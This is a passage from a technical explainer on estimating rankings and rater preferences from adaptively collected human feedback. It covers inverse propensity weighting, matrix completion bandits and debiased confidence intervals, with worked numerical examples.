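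Dividing each comparison's penalty by its propensity makes the three pairs count equally. The equation becomes $(\tfrac23-\sigma(d))+(\tfrac13-\sigma(2d))=0$, and its solution is $d=0$, a three-way tie. The tie doesn't match any of the true win rates either, because weighting doesn't correct the model, but it no longer depends on the sampling. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) define their target as the Bradley–Terry scores that fit best when all pairs have equal weight. Equal weight is a convention, and any other fixed weights would also keep the target the same when a platform changes its query rule. Removing the cycle itself would require separate rows for the three kinds of rater.

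Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show why the problem is general. If a model is wrong, even its best-fitting parameters leave errors that are positive in some situations and negative in others. These errors cancel only if the situations occur in the proportions that define the target. An unweighted fit uses the proportions that the query rule produced. Weighting by inverse propensities restores the intended ones.

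Real votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, though less dramatically. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Under Bradley–Terry, two language models' results against shared opponents determine how often each should beat the other. Based on those results, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3 per cent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7 per cent of 7,797. For the same predicted difference in strength, the log-odds of the stronger model winning were 1.37 times as large between versions of one model as between unrelated models, which would turn a predicted 70 per cent win rate into 76 per cent.

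Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Models that allow cycles predicted new votes little better than Bradley–Terry, so strong cycles between language models seem rare in these data. Arena's scores average over prompts, so cycles between individual replies to one prompt could still occur. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat the same failure in reward models as a hypothesis.

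Misspecification can harm confidence intervals more than rankings. Sargent and colleagues simulated comparisons of ten language models, using real prompts and replies and a reward model in place of the raters. They ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 comparisons each, drawing the pair at random 10 per cent of the time. They calculated 90 per cent intervals for all 45 score differences and recorded the lowest coverage, which is the smallest share of trials in which an interval contained its target.

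| Rule for the other 90% of queries | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs among the current top five models | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Pairs with close scores | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Extra queries for leading models, similar to Arena's 2025 rule | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Arena's 2024 rule for narrowing intervals | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Weights made no difference under the 2024 rule because that rule spread the queries almost evenly. The experiment doesn't separate misspecification from small-sample effects, but it shows that the harm from adaptive selection depends heavily on the selection rule.

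### Shrinkage in a low-rank fit

Low-rank methods often add a penalty to keep noise from creating spurious factors. One common version estimates a table $M$ from observed scores $Y$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(Y_{ij}-M_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_k s_k(M),$$

where the sum of squares runs over the filled cells. The singular values $s_k(M)$ measure the size of each factor's contribution to the table, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every cell is filled, the solution subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value of $Y$ and sets any that would become negative to zero. Penalising the squared entries of the two factor matrices has the same effect.

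In the A, B, C table with 2 subtracted from every score, the two non-zero singular values are both $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. Setting $\lambda=0.5$ reduces them to 1.23 and shrinks every entry by 29 per cent, so a 2-point gap between a rater's scores for the best and worst responses becomes 1.42. All the cells were filled, so query selection did not cause this error. Weighting cannot remove it because every propensity is equal.

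Shrinkage reduces small groups' scores by a larger proportion. In the example of 950 raters and a minority of 50 who care about different responses, the singular values are about 43.6 for the majority's factor and 10 for the minority's. A penalty of $\lambda=5$ reduces the majority's scores by 11 per cent and the minority's by half, and $\lambda=10$ reduces the minority's scores to zero.

A shrunken estimate may still predict better than an unpenalised one when data are scarce, since it is less sensitive to noise, but a confidence interval around it would be centred in the wrong place. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a broader form of this problem, called plug-in bias. If an analyst fits a flexible model of preferences and calculates rankings from its predictions, errors in the predictions carry over into the rankings.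 The remedy is to add a correction based on the observed answers. The matrix estimator of Duan and colleagues combines such a correction with inverse propensity weights.

### The case for leaving out the weights

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a platform can choose queries very unevenly and still recover the right scores without weights. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, is therefore too strict when it lists unbiased sampling among the model's assumptions.

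The reason lies in the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under a given set of scores $s$. For a sequence of $T$ queries and answers it is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(Q_t)\;P_s(Y_t\mid Q_t,X_t).$$

The propensities may depend on every earlier answer, but given those answers, they don't depend on the unknown scores. They therefore multiply the likelihood of every candidate $s$ by the same amount and don't change which $s$ maximizes it. Bakshi and colleagues rely on this argument when they fit Arena's votes without correcting for adaptive sampling. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, use the closely related fact that, under a correct model, the error in each answer averages zero given the query and the history, whatever the propensity. So with enough information about every score, maximum likelihood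 is consistent, meaning its estimates approach the true scores as data accumulate.

The unweighted maximum-likelihood fit is also usually more precise. Suppose that A, B and C are equally good, so that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that a platform collects 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions as before: 45 per cent A–B, 45 per cent B–C and 10 per cent A–C. In large-sample theory, the standard error of the estimated difference between A and C is 0.11 without weights and 0.14 with them, so the weighted fit would need about 1,600 comparisons to match the unweighted one. Two-thirds of the weighted estimate comes from the 100 direct comparisons, whereas the unweighted estimate comes mostly from the 900 comparisons that involve B. Using this indirect evidence is efficient if the model is right, but it is also what reversed the A–C preference in the cycle.

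A consistent estimate can still be biased in small samples. The plain average in the two-question example is a maximum likelihood estimate, yet its expected value is 0.375. Intervals can also be invalid even in large samples. When two options are equally good, an adaptive rule may send most queries to either one depending on the early answers, so the precision of the estimates depends on chance. Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds with two such options, and the standardised errors of the plain average didn't follow the normal curve that ordinary intervals assume. Weighting each answer by the square root of the inverse propensity brought the errors much closer to that curve. Some weighting can therefore help even when the model is correct.

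A different objection to weighting applies when the reward model is a large neural network. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied systems that choose which examples people should label. Correcting for the selection improved a linear regression that was too simple to fit the data. But it slightly worsened the test results of a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified images of digits, even though it removed the selection bias and reduced the variance of the estimated loss. They attribute this to two errors that had partly cancelled before the correction. The selected examples were unusually hard, which made the loss look too high, while overfitting made it look too low.

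This result came from a small image model and may not carry over to reward models that start from a trained language model. It does suggest using weights for estimation and evaluation before relying on them in training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting in evaluation, where fitting no longer distorts the result and the correction has little downside.

A platform that records propensities can fit the scores both with and without weighting, so it doesn't have to choose in advance. If the model is correct, both fits approach the same scores. If they differ by more than sampling error can explain, either the model is wrong or one of the assumptions behind weighting has failed. The comparison is worth making because low rank is at best an approximation to people's preferences.

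### What weighting requires

IPW needs the correct propensity of every query the platform asked. A platform that draws queries with a random number generator can record each query's probability when it draws the query. Reconstructing the probability afterwards is harder. Recording a propensity of 0.1 when the true value was 0.05 would halve that query's average contribution.

Inverse propensity weighting requires every relevant query to have a non-zero propensity. In the two-question example, a platform that never asks the second question after a disapproval has no answers from those cases to reweight, so the estimate stays at 0.375. The error is worse in the A, B, C example and cannot be detected from the data. If the platform never compares A with C, one set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure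 is 33 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues show that the error in an estimated average loss equals the part that the excluded items would have contributed. Comparisons between different models have zero propensity in the later turns of PRISM's conversations, which involved only one model each. Guo and Xu make the stronger assumption that every propensity is at least some fixed positive minimum.

Finally, the selection must not depend on unrecorded information related to the answer. Suppose half the raters approve of a response, but half of those who disapprove leave without answering. Two-thirds of the recorded answers are then favourable. The platform showed the response to everyone, so its propensities are all 1 and weighting changes nothing. Unweighted maximum likelihood has the same bias. Sargent and colleagues call the premises mild because a platform controls which pairs it shows, but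 the platform has much less control over who votes.

### Other meanings of debiasing

In work on reward models, "debiasing" often means removing a preference for superficial features such as length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite evidence that people chose the longer response in 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in public datasets, a tendency that reward models amplify. Like inverse propensity weighting, their method reweights comparisons, but it bases the weights on how each comparison would affect the model's benchmark results. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on test pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent where style favoured the right one.

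IPW does not correct biases in raters' answers. If raters choose the longer reply 60 per cent of the time, a correctly weighted estimate will approach 60 per cent, whether the cause is useful detail or a habit of equating length with effort. If a rater tends to pick whichever reply appears first, that bias will also remain after weighting. Correcting for it requires a model of the habit, such as the separate term for presentation order that Frauen and colleagues include in their version of Bradley–Terry.

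## Epsilon-greedy selection with online matrix completion

To weight its data by inverse propensity, a platform has to choose queries partly at random and know the probability of each choice. The matrix completion bandit, which Duan and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025, does both as it collects data and updates its low-rank tables after every answer.

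### Raters, prompts and responses as a bandit problem

In the parking study, the algorithm receives a city block and an hour, and chooses a high or low price. Each price has its own table, with a row for every block and a column for every hour. Human feedback can be arranged the same way, with a row for every rater and a column for every prompt.

| Matrix completion bandit | Parking prices | Human feedback |
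|---|---|---|
| Row | city block | rater |
| Column | hour | prompt |
| Arm | high or low price | response shown |
| Reward | closeness to the target occupancy | rating |

Suppose that every prompt has a brief response, arm 0, and a detailed response, arm 1. The table $M_0$ holds each rater's expected rating of each brief response, and $M_1$ does the same for the detailed ones. When rater $i$ arrives with prompt $j$ at step $t$, the platform shows response $a$ and receives the rating

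$$Y_t = M_a(i,j) + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is random error with mean zero. The rater's preference is the difference $M_1(i,j)-M_0(i,j)$, which is positive if the rater likes the detailed response better. The platform sees only one of the two ratings, so it has to estimate this difference from two incomplete tables.

Both tables must have low rank, but the arms don't need a consistent meaning such as "brief" and "detailed". If a few traits explain the ratings of all responses, any selection of those responses forms a low-rank table, because leaving out columns can't raise the rank. The algorithm fits each table separately, so a rating of a detailed response has no effect on the estimates for brief ones. Placing the tables side by side would let them share one vector per rater. If the joint table also had rank $r$, it would have about $r(d_1+2d_2)$ unknowns instead of $2r(d_1+d_2)$, but the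 proofs don't cover that version.

The model also assumes that the noise in an arm's ratings has the same variance in every cell. Ratings on a bounded scale can't quite satisfy this, since a rating with an expected value of 4.9 out of 5 has little room to vary. Violating this assumption mainly affects confidence intervals.

### The starting estimate

The algorithm needs a nonzero initial estimate. If every rater and prompt vector started at zero, they would all stay there, because each update to a rater vector is a multiple of a prompt vector, and vice versa. The platform therefore starts with older data or a period of random choice, and fits each table with an offline method, such as the penalised fit that shrinks singular values.

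The same fit helps to set the rank. A scree plot shows the singular values from largest to smallest. It usually falls steeply and then levels off, and the number of values before the bend is a reasonable choice of rank. If the bend is unclear, Duan and colleagues recommend a slightly larger rank, because too small a rank loses information. Another reason to choose a larger rank with raters is that a factor that matters to few people, as in the example of 950 raters and a minority of 50, has a small singular value and can look like noise.

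Ratings from 1 to 5 also have an average well above zero, which takes up a factor of its own. In a table of 1,000 raters by 1,000 prompts with an average rating of 3, that factor has a singular value of about 3,000, while a trait that typically moves ratings by half a point has a singular value of about 500. The algorithm converges more slowly when the singular values are very unequal. Subtracting 3 from every rating before fitting avoids much of this problem and leaves the differences between responses unchanged.

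### Choosing a response

When rater $i$ arrives with prompt $j$, the platform compares its current estimates of $M_0(i,j)$ and $M_1(i,j)$. With probability $1-\varepsilon_t$ it shows the response with the higher estimate, and with probability $\varepsilon_t$ it picks one of the two at random. The random pick lands on the apparently better response half the time, so the propensities are

$$\pi_t(a)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if response } a \text{ looks better},\\ \varepsilon_t/2 & \text{if it looks worse.}\end{cases}$$

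With $K$ responses to choose from, epsilon-greedy selection picks the apparent best with probability $1-\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_t/K$ and each of the others with probability $\varepsilon_t/K$. For two responses and $\varepsilon_t=0.2$, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

Many bandit algorithms explore without randomness. An upper confidence bound rule, for example, adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and always picks the response with the highest total. Given the record so far, one response has a propensity of 1 and the other 0, so inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for the selection. Duan and colleagues state that such a rule would have a similar guarantee on total reward, but they use epsilon-greedy selection because it makes the weighting possible.

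### Updating the tables after each rating

For the detailed responses, the algorithm aims to minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{t:\,a_t=1}\frac{1}{\pi_t(1)}\left(Y_t-u_{i_t}^\top v_{j_t}\right)^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the response shown, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors for rater $i$ and prompt $j$ in that table. The brief responses have their own vectors and an equivalent sum. Without the weights, and with $\varepsilon_t=0.2$, a cell where the detailed response looks better would count nine times as much as a cell where it looks worse. The table for detailed responses would then fit best for the people who like them.

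Solving this problem again after every rating would take too long. Jin, Kakade and Netrapalli (2016), in *Provable Efficient Online Matrix Completion via Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, analysed a much cheaper procedure that changes only one row vector and one column vector at a time. They assumed that entries arrive at random and without noise. Duan and colleagues add the propensity, so that after rater $i$ gives response $a$ to prompt $j$ the rating $Y_t$, the update is

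$$u_i \leftarrow u_i+\frac{\eta_t}{\pi_t(a)}\left(Y_t-u_i^\top v_j\right)v_j,\qquad v_j \leftarrow v_j+\frac{\eta_t}{\pi_t(a)}\left(Y_t-u_i^\top v_j\right)u_i.$$

Both right-hand sides use the old vectors. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how far one rating can move the estimate.

An example with two raters, two prompts and one factor can be worked by hand. For the detailed responses, let raters 1 and 2 have values 2 and 1, and let prompts 1 and 2 have the same values. For the brief responses, let every predicted rating be 3. When rater 2 arrives with prompt 1, the detailed response has a predicted rating of $1\times2=2$, which is lower than the brief response's 3. At $\varepsilon_t=0.2$, the platform shows the detailed response with probability 0.1. Suppose it is shown and the rater gives it a 4.

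The prediction was 2 points too low. With $\eta_t=0.01$, the weighted step is $0.01/0.1=0.1$. Rater 2's value rises from 1 to $1+0.1\times2\times2=1.4$, and prompt 1's value rises from 2 to $2+0.1\times2\times1=2.2$.

| Predicted rating of the detailed response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, prompt 1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Rater 1, prompt 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 2, prompt 1 | 2 | 3.08 |
| Rater 2, prompt 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

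One rating has changed three predictions, because rater 2 now looks easier to please and prompt 1's detailed response looks better for every rater. For rater 2 and prompt 1, the detailed response now has a higher predicted rating than the brief one, so its propensity will be 0.9 next time. If its propensity had already been 0.9, the same rating would have raised the prediction only to 2.11.

After the update, the algorithm rebalances the rater and prompt values. Multiplying all rater values by 10 and dividing all prompt values by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged but distort the next update. In the example, rater 2 would start at 10 and prompt 1 at 0.2. The same rating would move them to 10.04 and 2.2, for a predicted rating of 22.1 on a five-point scale. To prevent this, the algorithm computes a singular value decomposition of the updated table and divides each singular value equally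 between the rater and prompt values. In the example, the squared rater values add up to 5.96 and the squared prompt values to 5.84. Rebalancing makes both sums 5.90 without changing any prediction.

Decomposing the whole table at every step would be slow, but Jin and colleagues found an equivalent calculation that decomposes only $r\times r$ matrices. With five factors, these matrices have 25 entries regardless of the number of raters.

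### A constant phase and a decaying phase

If the platform cut back exploration too early, it would collect few ratings of responses that had looked bad by chance. Duan and colleagues therefore divide the $T$ requests into two phases. During the first $T_0=C_0T^{1-\gamma}$ requests, $\varepsilon$ stays constant. Afterwards it falls as

$$\varepsilon_t=c\,t^{-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $C_0$ and $c$ are constants that the platform chooses. A larger $\gamma$ means a shorter constant phase and less exploration afterwards. With $\gamma=0$ exploration never fades.

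One of their simulations had 60,000 requests, with a constant $\varepsilon=0.6$ for the first 20,000 and $\varepsilon_t=10\,t^{-1/3}$ after that. The apparently worse arm's propensity was therefore 0.30 in the constant phase, 0.18 when the decaying phase began, and 0.13 at the end. Exploration continues to the end because the correction used for confidence intervals needs some observations of each arm.

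As propensities fall, the weights grow, and a single rating could distort the estimates. In the worked example, a propensity of 0.005 would have made the step 2 and the prediction 54. The algorithm avoids this by shrinking the step size in proportion to the exploration rate, with $\eta_t=\varepsilon_t\eta$ in the decaying phase. An exploratory rating then has a weighted step of $\varepsilon_t\eta/(\varepsilon_t/2)=2\eta$, however rare exploration becomes. Ratings of the apparently better response have steps of roughly $\varepsilon_t\eta$, so they move the estimates less and less.

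Both $T_0$ and the step size depend on $T$, so the platform must know in advance how many ratings it will collect. An annotation contract usually fixes that number, but a public voting site collects ratings with no set endpoint.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Let $\nu_a$ be the standard deviation of the noise in ratings of response $a$, and let there be at least as many raters as prompts, so that $d_1\ge d_2$. The main result of Duan and colleagues, their Theorem 1, is that from the end of the constant phase onwards, the estimates $\widehat M_{a,t}$ satisfy

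$$\max_{i,j}\left|\widehat M_{a,t}(i,j)-M_a(i,j)\right|^2\le C\,\nu_a^2\,\frac{r\,d_1\log^4 d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}}$$

with probability at least $1-8d_1^{-100}$ at each step. In words, the largest error in the table is at most proportional to the noise and to the square root of $rd_1/T^{1-\gamma}$, apart from logarithms. Halving the bound takes four times as many ratings at $\gamma=0$ and eight times as many at $\gamma=1/3$. With $K$ responses per prompt, the bound on the squared error is $K$ times as large, because the responses share the ratings but not the tables.

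The bound stays the same throughout the decaying phase. In the constant phase, each update removes a fraction of the starting error roughly proportional to $1/T^{1-\gamma}$, so wearing that error down takes a multiple of $T^{1-\gamma}$ updates. This is why the constant phase has this length.

The theorem has several conditions. The constants $C$ in these formulas differ from one another, and the theorem doesn't give their values. The number of ratings must satisfy

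$$T\ge C\,r^3\,d_1^{1/(1-\gamma)}\log^2 d_1,$$

and the smallest non-zero singular value of either table, $s_{\min}$, must satisfy

$$\frac{s_{\min}^2}{\nu_0^2+\nu_1^2}\ge C\,\frac{r\,d_1^2d_2\log^2 d_1}{T^{1-\gamma}}.$$

The factors must be spread over many raters and prompts, and the largest singular value must not be too many times the smallest. The starting error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in each table, must be a small fraction of $s_{\min}$. A starting estimate that leaves out the minority's factor in the 950-and-50 example has an error of exactly $s_{\min}$, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Each request must also be an independent, uniform draw from all cells.

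Because the matrix is low-rank, the required number of ratings at $\gamma=0$ grows with the number of raters rather than the number of cells, up to logarithmic factors. At $\gamma=1/3$ it grows as $d_1^{3/2}$, so a platform with four times as many raters needs eight times as many ratings, or twice as many from each person.

The formula gives a sufficient condition, and the method can work with far fewer observations. For the simulated 300 by 300 tables with rank 2 and $\gamma=1/3$, the formula gives 1.35 million observations even if $C$ is only 1, but the standardised errors followed the predicted normal curve after 60,000.

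But those simulations had an unusually clear signal. If a factor typically contributes $b$ points to a cell, its singular value is $b\sqrt{d_1d_2}$, and the signal condition becomes

$$T^{1-\gamma}\ge C\,r\,d_1\log^2 d_1\,\frac{\nu_0^2+\nu_1^2}{b^2}.$$

In the simulations, the weakest factor contributed about 6.5 points, and the noise was 1 point. A trait that moves people's ratings by half a point, with the same noise, is 13 times weaker, so the smallest $T$ that satisfies the condition is 169 times as large at $\gamma=0$ and about 2,200 times as large at $\gamma=1/3$. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that the method works for subtle differences in taste.

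### Why every entry matters

Results on matrix completion often bound the total squared error over the table, or equivalently the average. The average can be small even when the errors for one rater are large. In a table of 1,000 raters by 1,000 prompts, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 points allows errors of 2 points in 625 cells, and all 625 could belong to the same rater.

The bandit compares two estimated entries for the rater who has just arrived, so both estimates must be accurate. If every entry's error is less than half the gap between the rater's expected ratings of the two responses, the response with the higher estimate also has the higher expected rating. Theorem 1 bounds both the largest and the average squared error across entries, and the two bounds are equal up to constants, so the guarantee is as strong for an individual rater as for the whole table.

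In *Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning*, Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere (2023) sought a bound on each entry's error for the same reason. They scaled up the observed entries, put zeros elsewhere and took the best rank-$r$ approximation. For well-behaved tables of fixed rank, they proved that the largest error is at most of order $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Duan and colleagues' bound has the same order at $\gamma=0$. The earlier result assumed that entries are chosen at random, independently of previous answers, whereas Theorem 1 allows the choice of arm to depend on them.

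### When the platform chooses the rater or the prompt

In Theorem 1 the platform chooses only the response, and the rater and prompt are drawn at random. Platforms that pay for judgements may want to choose the rater and prompt too. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) notes that standard RLHF systems don't choose whom to ask. On a conference recommendation task, its algorithm earned more reward when it could choose the rater than when it was given one at random.

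A moderately consistent rater can be more informative than a very consistent one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a number $\beta$ for each rater, with a higher $\beta$ meaning more consistent choices. The information in a comparison is proportional to $\beta^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of preferring the better output. For outputs whose scores differ by 1, this expression equals 0.20 at $\beta=1$, 0.42 at $\beta=2$ and 0.17 at $\beta=5$. It is lower at $\beta=5$ because a very consistent rater's answer is almost certain in advance.

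Choosing the rater or prompt changes the weights. Let $p_t(i,j)$ be the probability, given the record so far, that step $t$ concerns rater $i$ and prompt $j$, and let $\pi_t(a\mid i,j)$ be the probability of then showing response $a$. The propensity of the whole query is the product of the two. Suppose that the platform wants every cell to count equally, so that its target is the average

$$\frac{1}{d_1d_2}\sum_{i,j}\ell_a(i,j),$$

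where $\ell_a(i,j)$ is the expected squared error of the fitted value in that cell. The required weight is

$$w_t=\frac{1}{d_1d_2\;p_t(i,j)\;\pi_t(a\mid i,j)}.$$

The probabilities cancel, as in the general argument for inverse propensity weighting, so each cell contributes $\ell_a(i,j)/(d_1d_2)$ on average. If all cells are equally likely, $p_t(i,j)=1/(d_1d_2)$ and the weight is the usual $1/\pi_t$.

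Often raters arrive on their own and the platform chooses only the prompt, with probability $g_t(j\mid i)$. If the platform does not know how likely each rater was to arrive, it can use the weight $1/(d_2\,g_t\,\pi_t)$, which counts prompts equally but raters in proportion to how often they visit. This changes the estimation target, and frequent visitors will influence the factors more. Giving occasional visitors the same influence requires estimating each rater's arrival rate and puts large weights on raters who supply few ratings.

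The method of Liu and colleagues can't supply such weights in its original form. It always picks the rater and comparison that add most to a measure of total information and breaks ties at random, so the chosen query usually has a propensity of 1 and all others have a propensity of 0. Their estimator is unweighted maximum likelihood, which needs a correct preference model.

A platform can keep most of the benefit by following such a rule most of the time and drawing a cell at random otherwise. Sargent and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to guarantee every pair of models a minimum probability. Suppose a platform with 100 raters and 50 prompts, and so 5,000 cells, picks the cell the rule selects with probability 0.8 and a random cell with probability 0.2. Any other cell then has a probability of 0.00004, which gives it a weight of 5 before accounting for the choice of response. If the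 platform then shows the apparently worse response, which has probability 0.1, the weight rises to 50. Choosing cells adaptively therefore makes the largest weight five times what it would be with uniform arrivals.

Duan and colleagues extend their results to unequal cell probabilities that are known and fixed, dividing each update by both $\pi_t$ and the cell's probability. If the rarest cell's probability is a tenth of what it would be under uniform arrivals, their bound on the total squared error is ten times as large, and the required $s_{\min}^2$ is 100 times as large. Their bounds for this case cover the total error, not the error in each entry. The derivation of $w_t$ also holds when the cell probabilities depend on earlier answers, but it shows only that each step targets the right average, and nobody has extended Theorem 1 to adaptively chosen cells.

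If people choose their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, the platform doesn't control the cell probabilities. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, studied this problem with film ratings, where people mostly rate films they like. They took a complete table of ratings, revealed about 5 per cent of it with unequal probabilities they had set, and scored two sets of predictions. One set predicted five stars for some ratings that were actually one star, and the other did so for an equal number that were actually four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. An unweighted average over the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, reversing the order, because one-star ratings were seldom visible. With inverse propensity weights, the averages over repeated samples were 0.102 and 0.026.

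That success depended on knowing the probabilities. When people choose which prompts to rate, a platform has to estimate those probabilities from who rated what. Assigning at least some prompts at random gives the platform ratings with known propensities.

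## Inverse-propensity debiasing and confidence intervals

The matrix completion bandit updates its tables after every rating. These tables are accurate enough to choose responses but are a poor basis for confidence intervals, which require an estimate without systematic error and a formula for how much it varies. Gradient descent tends to produce simple tables even without an explicit penalty, so the errors in a cell may not average to zero.

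Han, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Online Statistical Inference for Matrix Contextual Bandit*, solved this problem by keeping two estimates of each table. They choose the next action with a biased, low-rank estimate and do inference with an unbiased estimate that isn't low-rank. In their setting, each decision depends on a matrix of measurements, such as a photograph of a patient's skin, and the reward is a weighted sum of those measurements plus noise. Duan and colleagues adapted the method to tables in which each observation concerns a single cell, and allowed exploration to fade over time.

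### Adding back the weighted residuals

When a rating arrives, the platform compares it with the estimate it held just before. The difference is the residual. Let $n=T-T_0$ be the number of requests after the constant phase. For response $a$, the debiased estimate of cell $(i,j)$ is the average

$$\widetilde M_a(i,j)=\frac1n\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T}Z_t(i,j),$$

$$Z_t(i,j)=\widehat M_{a,t-1}(i,j)+d_1d_2\,\frac{\mathbf 1\{(i_t,j_t)=(i,j),\ a_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}\left(Y_t-\widehat M_{a,t-1}(i,j)\right).$$

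If request $t$ concerns another cell or the platform shows another response, $Z_t$ is the previous estimate. Otherwise, the formula adds the residual divided by the probability of observing it. That probability is $\pi_t(a)/(d_1d_2)$, because each cell is equally likely to come up.

To see that $Z_t$ is unbiased, fix the history $H_{t-1}$ and write $g$ for the previous estimate $\widehat M_{a,t-1}(i,j)$, which is then a known number:

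$$\begin{aligned}
E[Z_t\mid H_{t-1}]&=g+d_1d_2\,E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{(i_t,j_t)=(i,j)\}\,\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}(Y_t-g)\,\Big|\,H_{t-1}\right]\\
&=g+d_1d_2\cdot\frac{1}{d_1d_2}\,E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a)}(Y_t-g)\,\Big|\,H_{t-1},(i_t,j_t)=(i,j)\right]\\
&=g+\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_t(a)}\left(M_a(i,j)-g\right)\\
&=M_a(i,j).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the assumption that requests arrive uniformly at random. The third uses the known propensity and the fact that ratings of response $a$ by this rater average $M_a(i,j)$. The guess $g$ cancels in the last line, however inaccurate it is. So every $Z_t$ has the same expected value, and their average does too. The proof doesn't require the table to have low rank.

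The debiasing correction requires the previous estimate rather than the updated one. The updated estimate depends on $Y_t$, so it is not fixed when the rating arrives. In the extreme case, an update that matched each new rating exactly would leave residuals of zero, and the correction would have no effect.

### One cell worked by hand

Suppose that a rater's expected rating of a response is 4, the current estimate is 3, and the noise has a variance of 1. The rater has just arrived with the relevant prompt, and the platform will show this response with probability 0.1. Leaving aside the factor $d_1d_2$, which allows for the chance that this cell came up at all, the corrected value is 3 if the platform shows the other response and $3+10(Y-3)$ if it shows this one. The second value averages 13, so the overall mean is

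$$0.9\times3+0.1\times13=4.$$

The variance depends on the size of the error in the guess. If the guess is wrong by $\delta$ and the noise variance is $\nu^2$, it equals

$$\frac{\nu^2+\delta^2}{\pi}-\delta^2.$$

Here $\delta=1$, so the variance is $2/0.1-1=19$. A correct guess would reduce it to 10, all from noise in the rating. A guess of 0, which is the same as weighting the raw ratings, would raise it to 154. A good low-rank estimate makes the correction more precise, but the correction is unbiased even without one.

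For the same reason, Duan and colleagues leave the constant phase out of the average. Estimates from that phase may still be far from the truth, and their errors would add to the variance. By Theorem 1, the largest error in each table is small compared with the noise by the end of the phase. In their main simulations, this discards 20,000 of 60,000 requests, which makes the intervals about 22 per cent wider than they would be with 60,000 equally useful requests. The discarded share shrinks as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is above zero.

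### Why the usual correction fails

Methods for data collected at random also add back residuals, but they use the final estimate and give every rating of response $a$ the same weight. If $N_a$ is the number of times the platform showed that response, the usual correction is

$$\widehat M_{a,T}(i,j)+\frac{d_1d_2}{N_a}\sum_{t:\,a_t=a,\ (i_t,j_t)=(i,j)}\left(Y_t-\widehat M_{a,T}(i,j)\right).$$

Suppose the platform shows the response half the time overall, but with probability 0.1 in the cell from the example. Dividing by $N_a$ treats the propensity as 0.5 everywhere. In this cell, the correction removes only a fifth of the error on average, moving the estimate from 3 to 3.2 instead of 4. In a cell with the same error and a propensity of 0.9, it overshoots to 4.8 on average.

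Using the final estimate is also a problem because it depends on all the ratings, including those meant to correct it. It also requires the platform to store every rating until the end. The inverse-propensity version needs only running sums, which the platform can update after each request.

### What the projection gains

The unbiased estimate of a single cell is far too noisy to use. In a table of 300 raters by 300 prompts, 40,000 requests leave most of the 90,000 cells without ratings. Duan and colleagues therefore finish by replacing $\widetilde M_a$ with its closest rank-$r$ approximation, which requires one singular value decomposition of the full table.

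The projected estimate of cell $(i,j)$ is approximately a weighted combination of ratings from the whole table. Let $w(k,l)$ be the influence of cell $(k,l)$. Before projection, the influence is 1 in the cell itself and 0 elsewhere. Afterwards, nearly all the influence is spread over row $i$ and column $j$, meaning the same rater's answers to other prompts and other raters' answers to the same prompt. The sum of squared influences, which determines the variance, falls from 1 to

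$$p_i+q_j-p_iq_j.$$

Here $p_i$ is the quantity that defined coherence for raters, and $q_j$ is its counterpart for prompts. They average $r/d_1$ and $r/d_2$. In a 300 by 300 table of rank 2, the typical sum is about 0.013, so projection reduces the variance roughly 75-fold. For a typical cell, this makes the variance approximately

$$\nu_a^2\,\frac{r(d_1+d_2)}{n}\times\text{the average of }\frac{1}{\pi_t(a)}.$$

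The fraction is the number of unknowns in the factorised table divided by the number of ratings.

Projection introduces a small bias, which Duan and colleagues prove is negligible under the conditions of their theorem. Their proof requires the table to have low rank, unlike the proof of unbiasedness above. If the chosen rank is too low, projection can remove a minority's preferences from an estimate that had represented them correctly on average.

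### Why rarely shown responses dominate the variance

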